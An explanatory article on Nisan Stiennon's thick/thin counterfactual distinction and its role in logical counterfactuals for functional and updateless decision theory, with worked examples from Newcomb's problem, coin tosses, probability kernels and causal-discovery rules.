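# Thick and thin counterfactuals: Nisan Stiennon's distinction in decision theory

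## Why decision theories need counterfactuals about logic

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have been the case had something been different. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions, relies on counterfactuals because the agent has to work out what would happen if it took each available action, including the ones it will not take. In 2018 Nisan Stiennon distinguished a "thin" notion of counterfactual, which covers any consistent rule for varying one thing while holding another fixed, from a "thick" notion, which also picks out the right rule. A good thick notion exists for physical events, but nobody had one for facts of logic and mathematics, such as what a given computer program returns. Yet functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) depend on counterfactuals about such facts. Both theories developed around the Machine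 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

### What a fixed program could have done

The standard rule of choice is to maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it in a form that leaves room for disagreement about counterfactuals:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the value of an outcome to the agent, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o would occur if the agent did a. The formula is the same in rival theories, but the hooked arrow means something different in each. In evidential decision theory (EDT), P(a ↪ o) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given a, so the best action is the one the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. In causal decision theory (CDT), the standard academic theory, P(a ↪ o) depends only on what the action would cause.

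If the agent is a deterministic program with a fixed input, its output follows from its code by logic alone. If that output is "Low", then "the program returns High" is false in the same way that 6288 + 1048 = 3159 is false, and no change to the physical world would make it true. To choose well, the program still has to evaluate what would happen if it returned High. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) concluded that even the definition of a best decision was incomplete, because it requires an environment in which a deterministic part behaves differently from how it actually behaves, and no theory said how to construct one.

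A logical counterfactual, which philosophers also call a "counterpossible", is a counterfactual whose supposition is logically false. Ordinary logic gives little help with these, because anything follows from a contradiction. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein give a small example. Three actions, High, Med and Low, have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program being evaluated just returns Low. An evaluator starts with the best payoff and searches for a proof of the form "if the program returns this action, the payoff is 3". Since the program provably does not return Med, the statement "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3" has a proof, and an evaluator that tries Med before High will recommend Med. The fault disappears when the evaluator judges its own options, but it suggests that logical implication is the wrong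 reading of "what would happen if".

Some logical counterfactuals nonetheless seem to have sensible answers. The same paper uses the example of P = NP, which means roughly that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equalled NP, much of the Internet's cryptography would fail, and this judgement seems to hold even if someone proves that P and NP differ.

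### Pearl's answer for physical events

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out what to change and what to keep in counterfactuals about physical events. He starts from a structural model, which is a set of equations, each giving the value of one variable in terms of the others and of unmodelled background conditions. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives three steps for finding out what would have happened had X been different: to infer the background conditions from what actually occurred, to replace the equation for X with the supposed value while leaving every other equation alone, and to compute the result.

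His example is the assassination of President Kennedy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kennedy dies if either Oswald or a second gunman shoots, and that there is a 1% chance that a second gunman is ready to fire, whatever Oswald does. Oswald shot and Kennedy died. Step one leaves the probability of a second gunman at 1%, because Oswald's shot is enough to explain the death. Step two replaces the equation that determined Oswald's conduct with "does not shoot". In step three, Kennedy dies only if the second gunman fires, which has probability 1%. The claim that someone else would have killed Kennedy if Oswald had not is therefore almost certainly false.

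Conditioning gives a different result. If we keep the known fact that Kennedy was shot dead and then learn that Oswald did not do it, someone else must have. People accept this second statement as readily as they reject the first. The results differ because conditioning holds the death fixed, whereas Pearl's procedure recomputes it as an effect of the shot in the model.

CDT applies the same surgery to choices. The agent removes the links between its action and the action's causes, sets the action to each option in turn, and compares the results.

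### Newcomb's problem

Some theorists adopted counterfactuals about logic because of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B, and may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

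CDT performs the surgery on the physical act. Let p be the probability that box B is full. The act cannot change p, so taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

FDT performs the surgery on the output of the algorithm that the agent runs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the predictor can be reliable only because she has something like a working model of that algorithm. They compare her prediction and the agent's act to the displays of two calculators computing 6288 + 1048 on opposite sides of the globe. If the algorithm returned "one box", box B would be full with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. If it returned "two boxes", the expected sum would be 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the FDT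 agent takes one box. On this view, CDT's hypothetical, in which the agent acts differently while every other effect of the same computation stays the same, is like supposing that a working calculator shows 3159 while the sum remains 7336.

Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that this is no reason to become irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not to how it decides, and that the agent has some control over what it decides. The dispute is still open. Someone who accepts CDT can analyze Newcomb's problem with Pearl's method alone, but a one-boxer who reasons as FDT prescribes needs to know what would follow if a particular algorithm, on a particular input, returned something it does not return.

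Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent can't avoid this problem by asking "What if I ran a different algorithm?", even though that question supposes nothing contradictory. The predictor models the algorithm that the agent actually runs, so the agent would have to imagine her predicting as though that algorithm behaved like the other one, which is again an impossible supposition.

FDT also cannot treat every correlation as a dependence. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem once the variables are relabelled. FDT still recommends smoking, because the lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, does not work out what the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lesion story is contrived and would like philosophers to drop it,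 but it shows that two problems can share all their probabilities and still call for different counterfactuals. FDT therefore takes as an input a graph showing how a change in one logical fact would alter everything else. Pearl had explained how to recover causal graphs from observation and experiment, but no such method existed for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a philosophical paper defending FDT, calls it the most important of the theory's new conceptual problems.

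### Choosing a policy before looking

In UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent also chooses an algorithm's output, but it chooses a whole policy, a mapping from observations to actions. It picks the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with blackmail. A researcher who can read an agent's source code can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases it only when sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so an agent that decides at that point pays, which is why it gets blackmailed. An agent choosing among policies compares "pay if threatened", which loses $100 million, with "refuse if threatened", which loses nothing because the threat never comes. The comparison depends on what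 the researcher would have predicted if the agent's program had implemented the other policy. If the researcher copied the code long ago, the agent's present choice cannot causally affect that prediction, and only a logical counterfactual connects them.

FDT and UDT are similar. Like a UDT agent, an FDT agent doesn't update its picture of the world in the usual way; when it observes something, it asks about the output of its algorithm for that observation. In FDT's published equation, though, the agent chooses one action for the observation it has made. A participant in the mid-2018 forum thread *Let’s Discuss Functional Decision Theory* showed where this can fall short. Two people wake, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Each presses button A or B, and both win $100 if the buttons differ. The policy "A in red, B in blue" wins every time, but being in a red room gives no reason to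 prefer A unless the agent considers the two rooms together. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also ranges over policies, so the two theories may differ here only in presentation. Variants of both theories need logical counterfactuals.

### Uncertainty about logic

A program that is still deliberating does not yet know its output, so it is natural to treat that output as uncertain. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, from the familiar kind. Someone may be unsure what a known program will print because its input came from a coin toss they didn't see, and only observation can settle that. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, they can settle the question by thinking longer, without observing anything.

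Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about logical facts. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Every arithmetical truth, including any true claim about a digit of π, follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be certain of it from the start.

Garrabrant and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called a logical inductor. It gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities as it computes. Each probability acts as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. This condition implies, among other things, that the probabilities are logically consistent in the limit, and that if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the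 inductor learns to put about 10% on the claim that a given late digit is a 7. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees concern the long run.

The inductor gives a decision theorist a joint distribution. Since "X and Y" is itself a sentence with a price, the inductor supplies (approximately, at any finite time) the probability of every combination of truth values. For the sentences "the agent's program returns one box" and "the predictor's program returns one box", the prices might put 49.5% on both being true, 49.5% on both being false, and 0.5% on each way of disagreeing. Given either sentence, the other is then 99% likely. As in the lesion problem, these probabilities don't determine whether an arrow runs from one program to the other or from some shared algorithm to both. Pearl's surgery can't be done without those arrows.

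### Conditioning on what the agent will not do

An agent with only a joint distribution can still condition. The probability of a result Y given the action a is

P(Y | A = a) = P(Y, A = a) / P(A = a)

With the prices above, the probability that the predictor expects one box, given that the agent takes one, is 0.495 / 0.5, or 0.99, and the agent can compare its options as EDT recommends. But suppose it has worked out that it will take one box. Then P(A = two boxes), the denominator for any probability conditional on taking two boxes, is zero, and so is the numerator, which can't exceed it. Since 0/0 is undefined, the agent's beliefs are compatible with any answer to the question of what would happen if it took both boxes. This is a real possibility for a logical inductor, whose probabilities for refutable sentences, including sentences about what its own program does, go to zero in the limit.

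Yudkowsky and Soares describe an absurd case in which an EDT agent must choose between $1 and $100 and is certain it will take the $1. It cannot evaluate taking the $100, so it takes the $1, which makes its belief correct.

Defenders of EDT answer that no real agent is ever completely certain of what it will do. A little doubt makes the conditional probabilities defined, but the agent can still choose badly. Suppose that the agent almost always takes the $1, and takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray has scrambled its decision, which happens with some tiny probability ε. It must then pay $1,000 for a medical check. The probability of a cosmic ray given that the agent takes the $100 is ε/ε, which is 1 however small ε is. Conditioning therefore values taking the $100 at a loss of $900, so the agent takes the $1, as it expected to. Conditioning on taking the $100 makes the agent assume that its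 decision was scrambled, when it needs to work out what it would get by taking the $100.

In *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a reader of the FDT paper noticed that the theory rests on an unsolved problem about counterpossibles and asked what anyone had tried. The first person to reply said that much of the UDT family needs logical counterfactuals, but no one had found a dependable way to construct them. Researchers at MIRI were looking into logical inductors, exploration (having the agent act at random now and then, so that no action has probability zero), and logical updatelessness, which extends UDT so that the agent also does not update on facts it has learned by computing. The respondent had formalized logical counterfactuals only in toy settings, such as agents that search for proofs, and recommended these as the easiest place to start.

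There was no agreement on the general direction either. In a comment that another participant passed on, Nate Soares wrote that Wei Dai did not endorse FDT's reliance on graphs and hoped instead for an account that conditions on a logically uncertain distribution. Soares said he disagreed.

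## What the post says, and how many thin counterfactuals there are

Stiennon (2018) drew the distinction in *Counterfactuals, thick and thin*, a post of about 300 words published on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum on 31 July 2018. The argument starts from a coin toss in which you guess heads and the coin lands tails. How would the coin have landed if you had guessed tails?

### One coin, two answers

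The obvious answer is that it would still have landed tails. This answer changes the guess, A, while holding the coin, C, fixed. We could instead hold fixed X = A XOR C (exclusive or), which is true when the guess and the coin differ and false when they match. You guessed heads and the coin landed tails, so X is true. If we change the guess to tails and hold X fixed, the coin must still differ from the guess, so it lands heads.

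Holding C fixed keeps the way the coin fell, and holding X fixed keeps the fact that you guessed wrong. Stiennon calls the second answer silly, since we have a causal model in which guesses don't affect how coins land. One reader objected that the question is physical and less trivial than it looks, because saying a different word might disturb the toss a little, and the chance of heads would then be between 0% and 50%. Stiennon asked whether it would matter if you guessed after the toss but before seeing the coin. The reader agreed that the chance would then be zero, and Stiennon conceded that this was the better way to set up the example.

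The probabilities alone don't favour either answer. Whatever you guess, C is heads half the time and X is true half the time. C equals A XOR X, just as X equals A XOR C. If someone swapped the names C and X in the joint distribution, you couldn't tell. Another reader of the post made the same observation, that any two of the three variables can serve as the basic ones, with the third defined from them.

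The silly answer would be right for a rigged machine that randomly determines, before the player speaks, whether the player will be wrong, and then shows whichever face makes it so. Its record over thousands of plays would look just like that of a fair coin tossed in advance, yet a player who lost with heads would also have lost with tails. A forum participant in *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* makes the general point that a designer of physical devices can choose between mechanisms with the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. In the original coin example, we know which mechanism is used.

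Stiennon argues that we have no such knowledge about logical facts, only the joint distribution that a logical inductor supplies. Let A be the claim that a certain program returns "heads" and C the claim that some far-off digit of π is even. The inductor assigns probabilities to both C and "exactly one of A and C is true", but those probabilities don't determine which of the two to hold fixed.

Stiennon therefore wanted a thin concept that includes both choices, and left any preference between them to a thick concept such as Pearl's.

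### Counterfactuals as permutations

The post gives three definitions of a thin counterfactual, each more general than the one before. The narrowest, which covers the coin, applies when A and C are independent and discrete, and C is uniform, meaning all its outcomes are equally likely. A thin counterfactual then assigns to each value a of A a permutation φ(a) of the outcomes of C.

A reader asked why anyone would permute probabilities. The permutations in fact rearrange the outcomes, and Stiennon's reply explains how to use them. If you observe A = a and C = c, then under a different guess a' you would have observed

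C' = φ(a')(φ(a)⁻¹(c))

The inner part undoes the permutation for the actual guess, which recovers the quantity that stays fixed, X = φ(A)⁻¹(C). The outer part applies the permutation for the other guess. We get the XOR answer if φ(tails) leaves the coin alone and φ(heads) swaps heads and tails. You guessed heads and saw tails, so undoing the swap gives heads. φ(tails) leaves that unchanged, so C' is heads. If both permutations leave the coin alone, C' is tails, the ordinary answer.

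The post notes that there are often several thin counterfactuals without counting them, but the formula makes the count easy. Suppose C has n outcomes and there are m possible guesses. Each guess can have any of n! permutations, so there are (n!)^m ways to choose. Some of these amount to the same thing. If φ(heads) and φ(tails) both swap the faces, for example, the swaps cancel and the coin stays as it fell. In general, applying one extra permutation before every φ(a) only renames the values of X, so each counterfactual turns up n! times in the list. The number of distinct ones is

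(n!)^(m−1)

For a coin and two guesses, there are 2 thin counterfactuals. For a die and the guesses "odd" and "even", there are 6!, or 720, and only one of them leaves the die as it fell. If the player can name any of the six faces, there are 720⁵, or about 190 trillion.

Repeating the coin example also multiplies the number of possible sets of counterfactuals. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) considers systems of m input-output pairs in which each output either copies a fair random bit or combines it with the input by XOR. Knowing the result of every experiment that sets variables to fixed values would still leave 2^m compatible sets of counterfactuals, which is more than a million for twenty pairs.

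All this depends on the coin being fair. Suppose instead that it lands heads with probability 0.6, whatever you guess. If you guess tails, X is true when the coin lands heads, with probability 0.6, and if you guess heads, X is true when the coin lands tails, with probability 0.4. X is therefore no longer independent of A, and holding it fixed contradicts the given probabilities. A player who always guesses heads would have to conclude that if they had always guessed tails, the coin would have landed heads in 40% of tosses, rather than the 60% given by the distribution.

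### Matching outcomes when the probabilities are uneven

The second definition drops the requirement that outcomes be equally likely, and it lets the outcome, now called Y, depend on A. It starts from the joint distribution of the two variables. A thin counterfactual then consists of a random variable Z, which must be independent of A, and an isomorphism

A × Z ≈ A × Y

An isomorphism here is a one-to-one matching of outcomes that preserves their probabilities. This one must also commute with the projection to A, meaning that it leaves the value of A unchanged. Each value of A therefore has its own matching between Z and Y. You use the matching for the actual a to translate the Y you saw into a value of Z, then use the matching for a' to translate back into Y. For a fair coin, the possible matchings are the permutations of heads and tails.

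When Y varies continuously, there are many such dictionaries. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, give an example with two models. In the first, Y is a noise term with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. In the second, Y is the noise term when the cause is positive and minus the noise term when it is negative. Because the bell curve is symmetric, both models give the same joint distribution of the cause and Y. Suppose the cause was 1 and the outcome was y. Had the cause been −1, the outcome would have been y in the first model and −y in the second. Tan and colleagues can restore a unique answer only by assuming that any two models that fit the data translate into each other in the same way whatever the value of the cause.

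With only a few discrete outcomes, the matching definition is very strict. The coin with a 0.6 chance of heads has exactly one dictionary, since a 0.6 outcome can only match a 0.6 outcome, and so it has exactly one thin counterfactual, in which the coin stays as it fell. The definition gives this plausible answer only because of the particular probabilities. If Y = 1 has probability 0.7 under a1 and 0.3 under a2, the only possible matching pairs Y = 1 under a1 with Y = 0 under a2, which would mean that the outcome would have been different in every case.

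Usually no matching exists. For example, suppose Y = 1 has probability 0.7 under a1 and 0.5 under a2. Z would need outcomes of probability 0.7 and 0.3 to match the first distribution and two outcomes of probability 0.5 to match the second, so no relabelling can match both.

### Probability kernels

The third definition handles this case. It starts from a probability space A and a probability kernel κ: A → Y, a rule that assigns to each value of A a probability distribution over Y. A thin counterfactual now consists of a second probability space, Z, and a kernel λ: A × Z → Y that satisfies

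∫ λ(y | a, z) dP(z) = κ(y | a)

for every a and y. In words, λ gives the probabilities of the outcomes once both a and z are known, and averaging over z must give back the original probabilities. When a reader asked which sort of kernel this was, Stiennon admitted to having only just learned about kernels from another forum user, Diffractor, and to possibly using them wrongly. With the standard meaning of the term, the definition works.

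The post doesn't explain how to compute an answer from λ, but Stiennon's formula for permutations extends naturally. You use the observed a and y to update your beliefs about z, then use those updated beliefs to compute the distribution of Y under a'. This has the same form as Pearl's three steps.

Take the probabilities 0.7 and 0.5 again, and let Z be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here are two kernels that fit:

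- On the first, Y = 1 under a1 when z is below 0.7, and under a2 when z is below 0.5.
- On the second, Y = 1 under a1 when z is below 0.7, and under a2 when z is at least 0.5.

Suppose you observe a1 and Y = 1. Under both kernels, z must then be below 0.7. Under the first, Y would also have been 1 with a2 if z is below 0.5, which has probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Under the second, Y would also have been 1 with a2 if z is between 0.5 and 0.7, which has probability 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

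Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*, work out the general case of one cause and one effect with two values each. There are only four ways in which Y can respond to A, and the probabilities leave one number free. Let s be the share of cases in which Y would be 1 under either value of A. Their formulas then give the following:

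| | Share | First kernel | Unrelated outcomes | Second kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 under both | s | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Y = 1 only under a1 | 0.7 − s | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Y = 1 only under a2 | 0.5 − s | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Y = 1 under neither | s − 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Chance of Y = 1 under a2, having seen a1 and Y = 1 | s / 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

No share can be negative, so s lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the two kernels above are the extremes. Every value in between is also possible, so even this small problem has infinitely many thin counterfactuals. The middle column belongs to a Z with only one value, so nothing carries over from the actual case to the imagined one, and the observation is irrelevant. The kernel definition also allows for the possibility that a different guess might disturb the toss slightly, since λ can put the chance of heads at, for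 example, 20%, while permutations could only put it at 0% or 100%.

The numbers matter outside decision theory too. Gresele and colleagues imagine a patient, Alice, who has taken a treatment and wonders how she would have done without it. If 70% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated ones do, and Alice took the treatment and recovered, the chance that she would have recovered anyway is between 29% and 71%. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because nobody can both give Alice the treatment and withhold it. Gresele and colleagues show that evidence about a second cause of recovery can sometimes narrow it, because some combinations of counterfactuals for the two causes are inconsistent. But their method needs the causal graph as an input, and we don't have one for logical facts.

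*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives a continuous version in which Alice received a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5. Average scores are about 7.8 at that dose and 9.7 at a dose of 6. If patients keep their rank when the dose changes, Alice would have scored about 6.9 at the higher dose. If their ranks reverse, she would have scored about 12.6. Both models fit the same randomized trial perfectly. De Lara concludes that the counterfactual depends on a choice the analyst should make openly, since no experiment can test it.

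Pearl had already explained in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, a chapter of his textbook *Causality*, that purely probabilistic models can't define counterfactuals and that, apart from some pathological cases, infinitely many systems of equations generate any given distribution. The noise outsourcing lemma, a standard result that appears in *Generalized Engression Models* (2026), guarantees at least one such system under mild conditions, because it lets Y be written as a function of A and a single random number independent of A. Under those conditions, the kernel definition can always be satisfied, even when no matching exists.

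### Agreement before any observation

Although the post doesn't state this, all the thin counterfactuals for one kernel agree on average, because averaging λ over z gives κ by definition. Before you learn anything about the outcome, every one of them puts the chance of Y = 1 under a2 at 0.5.

The two kernels give different probabilities only once you observe something about Y. If you took a1 and saw Y = 1, the chance that Y would have been 1 under a2 is 0.71 on the first kernel and 0.29 on the second. If you saw Y = 0 instead, the chances are 0 and 1. The two observations have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the weighted average is 0.5 on both kernels. The kernels also agree if you learn only that you took a1, because Z is independent of A.

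An agent that compares a1 with a2 before seeing any outcome therefore doesn't need to choose among these counterfactuals. This fits the advice of the statistician Philip Dawid. De Lara reports that Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to be limited to the effects of interventions. But the agreement among these counterfactuals assumes a kernel κ, and a joint distribution doesn't define κ for any action that the agent is certain it won't take. In that case, thin counterfactuals can disagree even before an observation.

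### When a common cause affects both variables

Requiring Z to be independent of A also rules out Pearl's answer in some ordinary cases where a common cause affects both A and Y, though the post doesn't state this.

The smoking lesion problem is an example once its probabilities are specified. Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, that exactly those people smoke, and that 99% of them get cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. Consider a man who smoked and got cancer. On Pearl's account, he would still have got cancer if he hadn't smoked, because smoking doesn't affect whether he gets it. Under the matching definition, he wouldn't have, because with these probabilities the only possible matching pairs smokers who get cancer with non-smokers who don't.

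The kernel definition doesn't help if κ consists of the same conditional probabilities, because its thin counterfactuals must then all average to 1% cancer among people who don't smoke. But if nobody smoked, the lesion would still give cancer to half the population (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5), so none of these counterfactuals can match what would happen.

Pearl's answer is possible if κ is the interventional kernel, which gives the probability of cancer when someone makes people smoke or prevents them from smoking. That probability is 50% either way. Z can then stand for the lesion and everything else that affects cancer, and λ can make the outcome depend on z alone, so that the man would still have got cancer.

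Even then, λ leaves out part of what Pearl's method uses. If you know only that the man smoked, you infer in Pearl's first step that he has the lesion, so his chance of cancer without smoking would have been 99%. The kernel definition gives 50%, because it treats Z as independent of A, so his smoking is no evidence about the lesion. In his textbook, Pearl's condition for independent background factors is that the model include every common cause as its own variable. Gresele and colleagues assume at first that there is no hidden common cause. To meet Pearl's condition for logical facts, you would have to know which facts count as common causes of which others.

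## Looking for the right counterfactual in the structure of logic

Some logical facts seem to depend on others in one direction only. In Newcomb's problem, saying that the predictor's program returns "one box" because the agent's program does sounds natural, and saying the reverse sounds odd, although both are facts about what programs return. If logic has directed dependence of this kind, it could determine what to hold fixed in counterfactuals about programs, as physical causation does in counterfactuals about coins. FDT relies on something like this dependence. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Kocurek says that FDT's main challenges include the lack of a theory of counterpossibles and its counterintuitive verdicts in some cases.

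### What readers of the post proposed

The physical question became easy once Stiennon agreed to move the guess after the toss, because a guess can't change how a coin has already landed. One reader of *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* was not sure how physical uncertainty differs from logical uncertainty. One difference that matters here is that a program's output and a digit of π don't occur at a particular time, so we can't hold fixed whatever came first.

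Another reader suggested using simplicity instead of time. If we could rank logical sentences by simplicity, it would seem natural to hold the simpler one fixed. "The digit is even" is simpler than "exactly one of these is true: the program returns heads, the digit is even", so the digit would stay as it is. The reader acknowledged that someone could take the second sentence as basic and define the first from it, which would reverse the ranking. The reader thought having some ranking without cycles mattered more than which one it was, and that the choice might be arbitrary in roughly the way a choice of axioms is.

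But a ranking that looks sensible can still give FDT the wrong answer. In Newcomb's problem, "the predictor expects one box" is simpler than "the predictor is wrong about the agent", which mentions both parties. Holding the simpler sentence fixed keeps the contents of box B the same whatever the agent does, which is CDT's reason for taking both boxes. A one-boxer has to hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the prediction vary.

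The reader who pointed out that A, C and A XOR C are interchangeable saw three ways to proceed. The first was to impose an order on all variables, which seemed very hard. The second was to work out every counterfactual and average them. For the coin, the average gives heads half the time, as you would have said before seeing it land, so it discards the observation. The third was to assume that the three variables are abstractions from some hidden structure that has a direction, and to treat counterfactuals about the abstractions as a kind of type error. Stiennon thought that people had looked for causality-like structure in logic and found nothing useful.

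The post received little other attention. Rohin Shah summarized its argument on 6 August 2018 in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, but added that he didn't think he had understood the post and would not give an opinion.

### An intervention on a logical fact

Vivek Hebbar resumed the search in *Operationalizing FDT*, a post of 13 March 2026. Hebbar assumes at first that we have a graph of logical dependence and asks what it means to intervene on the graph.

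The test case is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert, and a driver who predicts people reliably will take you to town only if you are going to pay on arrival. Rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. Once you are in town, you would have 999 if you paid and 1,000 if you didn't, so paying seems pointless, but the driver doesn't rescue people who reason this way.

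Pearl's surgery on a physical action cuts the arrows leading into it. Nobody has to say what happens to observations of the action's effects, because the effects lie in the future and the agent hasn't seen them. In a logical graph, "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", and the hitchhiker has already observed it. Hebbar therefore has two choices to make, whether to cut the incoming arrows and whether to forget the downstream observations:

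| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

The agents in the left column could still pay if they had committed to it beforehand. Those in the right column compare 999 with 0, so they don't need to commit.

Hebbar is unsure which of the two paying versions is better. They give different answers in a case called logical XOR blackmail, which is like the coin example but with something at stake. Early in life, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning money does not affect how long you live. If you hold the proved statement fixed, burning the $10 means that you live, but if you hold your lifespan fixed, it only costs you $10. You burn the money under the version that leaves the incoming arrows in place, but not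 under the version that cuts them. Hebbar also considers rejecting the case, because it is hard to see how anyone could prove such a statement if burning the money had no logical influence on dying.

An earlier proposal, Chris_Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), also used forgetting. It considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one only if the agent will take just that box on seeing the money. An agent that sees the million can infer that it will take one box, so it has nothing left to decide. Chris_Leong has the agent forget both what it will do and that it saw the million. That leaves two consistent possibilities, a one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 and a two-boxer who gets $1,000. Each is a way the world could have been, so the agent never has to imagine that a fixed program returns something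 it doesn't.

Erasing too much information causes problems, however. Suppose that after this choice, one-boxers choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers choose between nothing and $10 million. If the agent also forgets that it prefers more money, it can't predict its second choice, so one-boxing no longer has a definite payoff. Chris_Leong's solution is to evaluate a policy for all the choices at once. The general problem is knowing which information to erase. Hebbar's rule is to forget whatever is downstream, but applying it requires already having the graph.

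### Getting the arrows from probabilities

Hebbar proposes to find the graph through conditional independence, the method that statisticians use to infer physical causes from observations. *A simple rule for causation*, which Hebbar posted in February 2026, gives the main idea. If something is related to A but independent of B, then A is not a cause of B. Laziness, for example, is related to whether someone carries an umbrella but not to whether it rains, so carrying umbrellas doesn't cause rain. (Here "related" just means "not independent".)

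We can try the rule on the guess A, the coin C and X, which is true when they differ. Suppose that A and C are independent, and consider different probabilities for each:

| P(A = heads) | P(C = heads) | A and C | A and X | C and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | independent | independent | independent |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | independent | related | related |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | independent | independent | related |

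When both are fair, every pair of variables is independent and any two determine the third. The probabilities are symmetric, so the rule can't single out a variable.

With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the rule works. X is true 40% of the time when the guess is heads and 60% when it is tails. X is true 30% of the time when the coin lands heads and 70% when it lands tails. C is related to X but independent of A, so X does not cause A. By the same reasoning, X does not cause C. Unless there are hidden common causes, X must depend on the other two variables, so we should hold the coin fixed.

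In the last row, only the coin is fair. X is then true half the time whatever you guess, so A is independent of both C and X, and the rule can't distinguish them. Making the guess uneven therefore doesn't help when the coin is fair, as Stiennon's permutation definition requires. The rule does identify X when the coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, but the matching definition already allowed only one counterfactual in that case.

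Hebbar discusses accidental independence of this kind. If nature drew the strengths of causal relationships at random from a continuous range, the probability that they would cancel exactly is zero. Designed systems are the exception. A thermostat, for example, can hold a room so steady that its later temperature is unrelated to its earlier one. In logic, exact balance is common even without a designer. For example, a logical inductor learns to assign a 50% probability to a late digit of π being even.

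The rule does better on Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.7 to its program returning "one box", and the predictor errs 1% of the time whatever the agent does. Errors are then independent of the agent's output but correlated with the prediction. The predictor is wrong in about 0.4% of cases when she expects one box and in 2.3% when she expects two. So under the rule, the prediction does not cause the output, which is the result FDT requires. If the agent thought its two outputs equally likely, errors would also be independent of the prediction, and the test could not determine the direction of causation.

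Even with uneven probabilities, the test can't rule out a common cause, as in the smoking lesion problem, which can have the same numbers. Under Hebbar's rule, we conclude that A causes B only after a thorough search finds nothing related to A but not to B. If people smoke exactly when they have the lesion, smoking has no other cause to find, so the rule wrongly implies that smoking causes cancer. *A simple rule for causation* lists this kind of case as an exception. In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar calls the smoking lesion extremely confusing and takes no position on it.

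Hebbar accepts that different graphs can fit the same probabilities, but expects this to matter little in practice, because real causal graphs contain so many variables that one of them will usually rule out a false arrow. That is plausible for smoking, which has many causes besides genes, but nobody has shown that the logical facts around a decision are as varied.

### Shared proofs

Testing for independence also requires uncertainty. Once an agent has worked out the relevant facts, their probabilities are 0 or 1, and there are no correlations left to examine. One of Hebbar's suggestions is to go back to an earlier state of the agent's knowledge, such as an earlier step of a logical inductor.

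The other suggestion uses an idea from algorithmic information theory instead of probabilities. That theory measures how much two strings have in common by comparing the shortest program that produces both with the shortest programs that produce each one. By analogy, two logical facts are related, roughly, if proving them together takes less work than proving them separately. Hebbar would extend this from proofs to heuristic arguments, since people often become confident in a mathematical claim without a proof.

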